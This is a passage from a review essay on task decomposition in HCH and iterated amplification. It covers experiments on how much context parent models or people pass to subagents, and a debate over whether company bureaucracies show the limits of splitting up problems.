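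Someone who had read the whole review split these arguments into steps. The experiment therefore tests whether people can check a step without context, but not whether they could have thought of the right steps. It also compares the judges with people who saw no evidence, not with people who saw the complete argument, so it can't show how much the isolation reduced accuracy.

### Toy algorithms and whole novels

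The older experiments with machine learning models kept the purpose of each subtask fixed. In the five toy tasks that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei used in 2018, each call gave the model the relevant facts and a subquestion, but not the question it came from. The model learned to solve the tasks, but the subquestions were self-contained, so its success reveals little about lost context. No one had to work out how to split a task either, because a second model learned to choose the subquestions by imitating a hand-written algorithm.

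Wu, Ouyang and colleagues came closer to testing the loss of global context in 2021. Their model saw one passage of a novel and summaries of the earlier ones, so it could lack facts about the story. For example, it mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal when it had the purpose of its task but not the rest of the chapter. But the task was always to summarise, and a fixed procedure divided up the book. About 5% of the finished summaries matched the quality of summaries by people.

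### How much should a subagent know?

More recent studies have varied what a language model passes on when it hands work to another model, often called a subagent. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. A main model divided each question into tasks and gave each task to a subagent with a written instruction. The subagent received the instruction alone, with the main model's full context, or with whatever the main model had selected as relevant. The subagents' model, tools and system prompt stayed the same.

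The paper reports average scores of 86%, 84% and 96% for these three settings, but its results by difficulty level add up to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers out of 50, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Either way, selecting the context added only four to six correct answers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

According to Ruan and colleagues, subagents given no context failed because they lacked details from earlier steps, while those given the full context had to handle irrelevant material. The comparison is therefore mainly about facts the system had already found. Subagents may have had some information about the purpose in all three settings, since a main model that has the original question can mention it in the instruction.

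Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, studied the harm that extra context can do when it is out of date. They tested four small models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some received only the evidence for a task, such as a list of items to add up. Others also received a correct conclusion the parent had reached. A third group received the evidence, that conclusion, and up to 32 copies of an earlier conclusion the parent had withdrawn.

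The two studies show a similar pattern, using the recalculated figures for the first and the tests with 32 outdated copies for the second:

| Share of correct answers | No added context | Everything | Selected context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, 50 GAIA questions | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| Hu and Ramachandran, artificial tasks | 71.5% | 73.7% | 94.8% |

The results averaged in the second row varied widely between models. When given all the outdated copies, the model with 1.7 billion parameters did 19 percentage points worse than with no added context, while the two largest did 13 to 15 points better. On two sets of questions published by other researchers, selected context beat full context by 10 and 7 points.

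Hu and Ramachandran made sure that the evidence alone was enough to answer every question, so their study can't measure the harm from missing context. Their selected context is also unrealistically good, because the experimenters knew which conclusion was correct, while a parent might pass on the wrong one. When the models, including the largest, received the evidence with only the outdated conclusion, they adopted that conclusion between 69% and 97% of the time.

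Ruan and colleagues' way of selecting context was more realistic, because the main model had to choose it without knowing the answer. Their result suggests that a parent can often judge what a subagent directly below it will need. It doesn't show whether a parent can do this for subagents ten levels down.

*ReCAP* reports larger effects for its method, which puts the parent's plan back into the model's context after each subtask. The method improved results by 32% in one version of a simulated kitchen, where recipes take 10 to 57 steps, and by 29% in a harder version where the model can do other work while food cooks. But the methods it was compared with also planned and divided the tasks differently, so these gains can't be credited to the added context alone.

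### Instructions lost in a chain

The largest measured effect comes from an experiment that resembles Ought's relay. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, 1,284 tasks that simulate a student's academic year. For 207 of the tasks, the model needed information it had received more than 50 tasks earlier. The whole job was too long for one copy of the model to read, so whenever a copy's context filled up, it handed the remaining work to a new copy.

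In one version, the model could pass on its instructions and its full history by pointer. In the other, it could still create new copies, but it had to write out anything they needed to know. The results for tasks that needed old information were:

| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No memory between tasks | 24.8% |
| Instructions and history copied by hand | 38.5% |
| Instructions and history passed by pointer | 72.5% |

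On all 939 tasks that had a score, pointers raised the pass rate from 63.3% to 74.1%.

One exam question near the end required the model to remember a lecture from 291 tasks earlier. Models with pointers answered it correctly in five of six runs, but models without them failed in all 12. In one of the successful runs, the work had already passed through 65 handovers when the current copy searched the history for the terms in the question and found the lecture.

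The original instructions told the model to search its lecture notes before answering exam questions and to keep a record of its history. They also told every copy to pass on the instructions word for word. But after several handovers, both pieces of advice had disappeared or become badly garbled, and in nearly every run the model eventually stopped keeping a record. Even if an instruction had a 99% chance of surviving each handover, it would have only a 52% chance of surviving 65 of them.

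In this experiment the later copies lost part of the original request, and Li and colleagues changed little else between the two versions. But the pointers restored both the instructions and the history, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The copies also formed a chain in which each took over all the remaining work, whereas a node in HCH receives only a piece. The model that answered the exam question also knew which terms to search for, which a node in a tree often wouldn't.

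The question a parent sends can itself be the problem. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared models that delegate searches with models that use the search tools themselves. Delegation didn't consistently improve accuracy. It could make it substantially worse when the answer depended on events after the main model's training data ended, while the same model did much better with direct access to the tools.

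Stojanovska and colleagues found that recurring causes of failure included distorted questions, inefficient use of tools and the loss of information between the models, so their results don't isolate the effect of a badly worded question. Still, a model that has no information about a recent event will have difficulty choosing which details a search should include. When it searches for itself, it can correct the question after seeing the first results.

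### What companies suggest

The critic thinks that ordinary companies have already tested, on a much larger scale, whether people can split up difficult problems. In a deliberately one-sided essay, he wrote that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly this goes. He thinks most bureaucrats are decent people who try to help, so bad intentions can't fully explain the failures. In his view, organisations lack good coordination and clear boundaries between people's work.

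One of the critic's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for, and the lawyer knows the law. Even if they talk for as long as they like, he would expect a better contract from an owner who was also a legal expert. He has seen the same difference between product designers who could write code and those who couldn't. People have had strong financial reasons for centuries to solve this problem, and he sees no general solution.

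The example illustrates the loss of context well, because one person knows the purpose and another has the relevant knowledge. Copies in HCH have an advantage because they share general knowledge, but in weak HCH they have much less opportunity to talk than the owner and the lawyer.

The critic accepts that some work divides well, such as work on a production line. He objects that HCH must be able to split nearly everything, because a single part that people can't divide may ruin the answer. This is slightly too strict, since an indivisible part does no harm if one copy can finish it within its time limit. The objection is serious when the part needs weeks of one person's attention.

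Companies can deal with such a part by giving it to one employee for as long as it takes. A group of 100 people can therefore do anything that one of them could do alone in a month. The player who ignored the notes in the relay also worked alone, but in a tree with 15-minute limits this works only for problems that one person can solve in 15 minutes.

### Shared goals

One reply is that companies have conflicts of interest that HCH wouldn't. A participant in the debate pointed out that economic theories explain most of the inefficiency in organisations by assuming that people want different things. If everyone shared a goal, it would be hard to explain with these theories why large hierarchical firms exist at all. Employees also have reasons to claim credit for good results and avoid blame for bad ones, while copies working for the same user have much less to gain from this. And HCH has unlimited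 free labour, so it could put far more work into coordination than a company can.

The critic replied that coordination had been difficult even at start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked, though hardly anyone there tried to claim undeserved credit. Another participant described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, but they spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. This greatly reduced the negotiation, because people could judge from the price how much their plans could harm the others.

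The participant who had raised the point about shared goals accepted the example, but thought conflicts of interest might be a different sort of problem from work that is just detailed and expensive, which an unlimited supply of copies could do. The reply is fair when the copies know what work to do. It is less convincing when they lack global context. The friend who recommended the footbridge wanted the trip to go well, but didn't know about the grandmother.

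### One protocol for every copy

The researcher who had predicted the relay's difficulties replied more specifically that a company has to teach a complicated way of working together to every employee, while a tree that uses the same model at every node has to train that model only once. If a protocol takes 40 hours to learn, a company with 1,000 employees needs 40,000 hours of training, while a tree of any size needs 40. With the same total training time, a tree can therefore use a much more elaborate protocol.

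The critic found this convincing. But he said that if HCH's advantage over ordinary bureaucracies depends on the protocol, proposals should say much more about it, and testing a protocol on people should be a priority. He thought some of Ought's work came close to such a test.

Most participants in Ought's early trials had no settled protocol. Its Mosaic participants suggested rules, for example about whether a node should use its whole budget or return what it didn't need, but they had not yet followed any set of rules consistently. Poor results from these trials are therefore weak evidence that a well-trained team would also do poorly.

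A protocol could prevent some of the failures in a tree by requiring every parent to give the units it wants, explain its purpose and say whether the user is available to answer questions. The person would learn these habits before being copied, so no node would have to spend any of its 15 minutes reading about them. But the habits would be the same for every root question, so each parent would still have to recognise which of the facts it has are relevant to a particular subquestion.

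### Far more copies than employees

The same researcher also argued that HCH would be too large to compare with any company. After 100 rounds of training with two subquestions per question, the model would approximate a group of about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, copies. Even a rather poor imitation of such a group could use strategies that are impossible for a few thousand employees.

The critic objected that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. The trend might reverse at some enormous size, but one could defend almost any scheme that way. The researcher agreed that scale is an advantage only if larger groups do at least slightly better than smaller ones at every size, and thought that small teams of real people generally do better than individuals.

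The critic and the researcher agreed about small teams. The critic expected a few copies of himself to do much better than he could alone. He thought a large number would also do fine, mainly because they would choose not to involve most of the copies. The researcher imagined that a coalition of copies would do very well once they had time to get used to a protocol and improve it. They disagreed about what happens when a group becomes too large for its members to keep each other informed.

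Small experiments may not settle this, because supporters don't expect them to succeed at anything very hard. One supporter doubted that a few people with limited time could solve the hardest exercises in a textbook they hadn't read, but thought iterated amplification might work anyway. The supporter recalled that Ought had deliberately chosen tests like this, which would help make the case for safety if they succeeded but wouldn't rule the method out if they failed.
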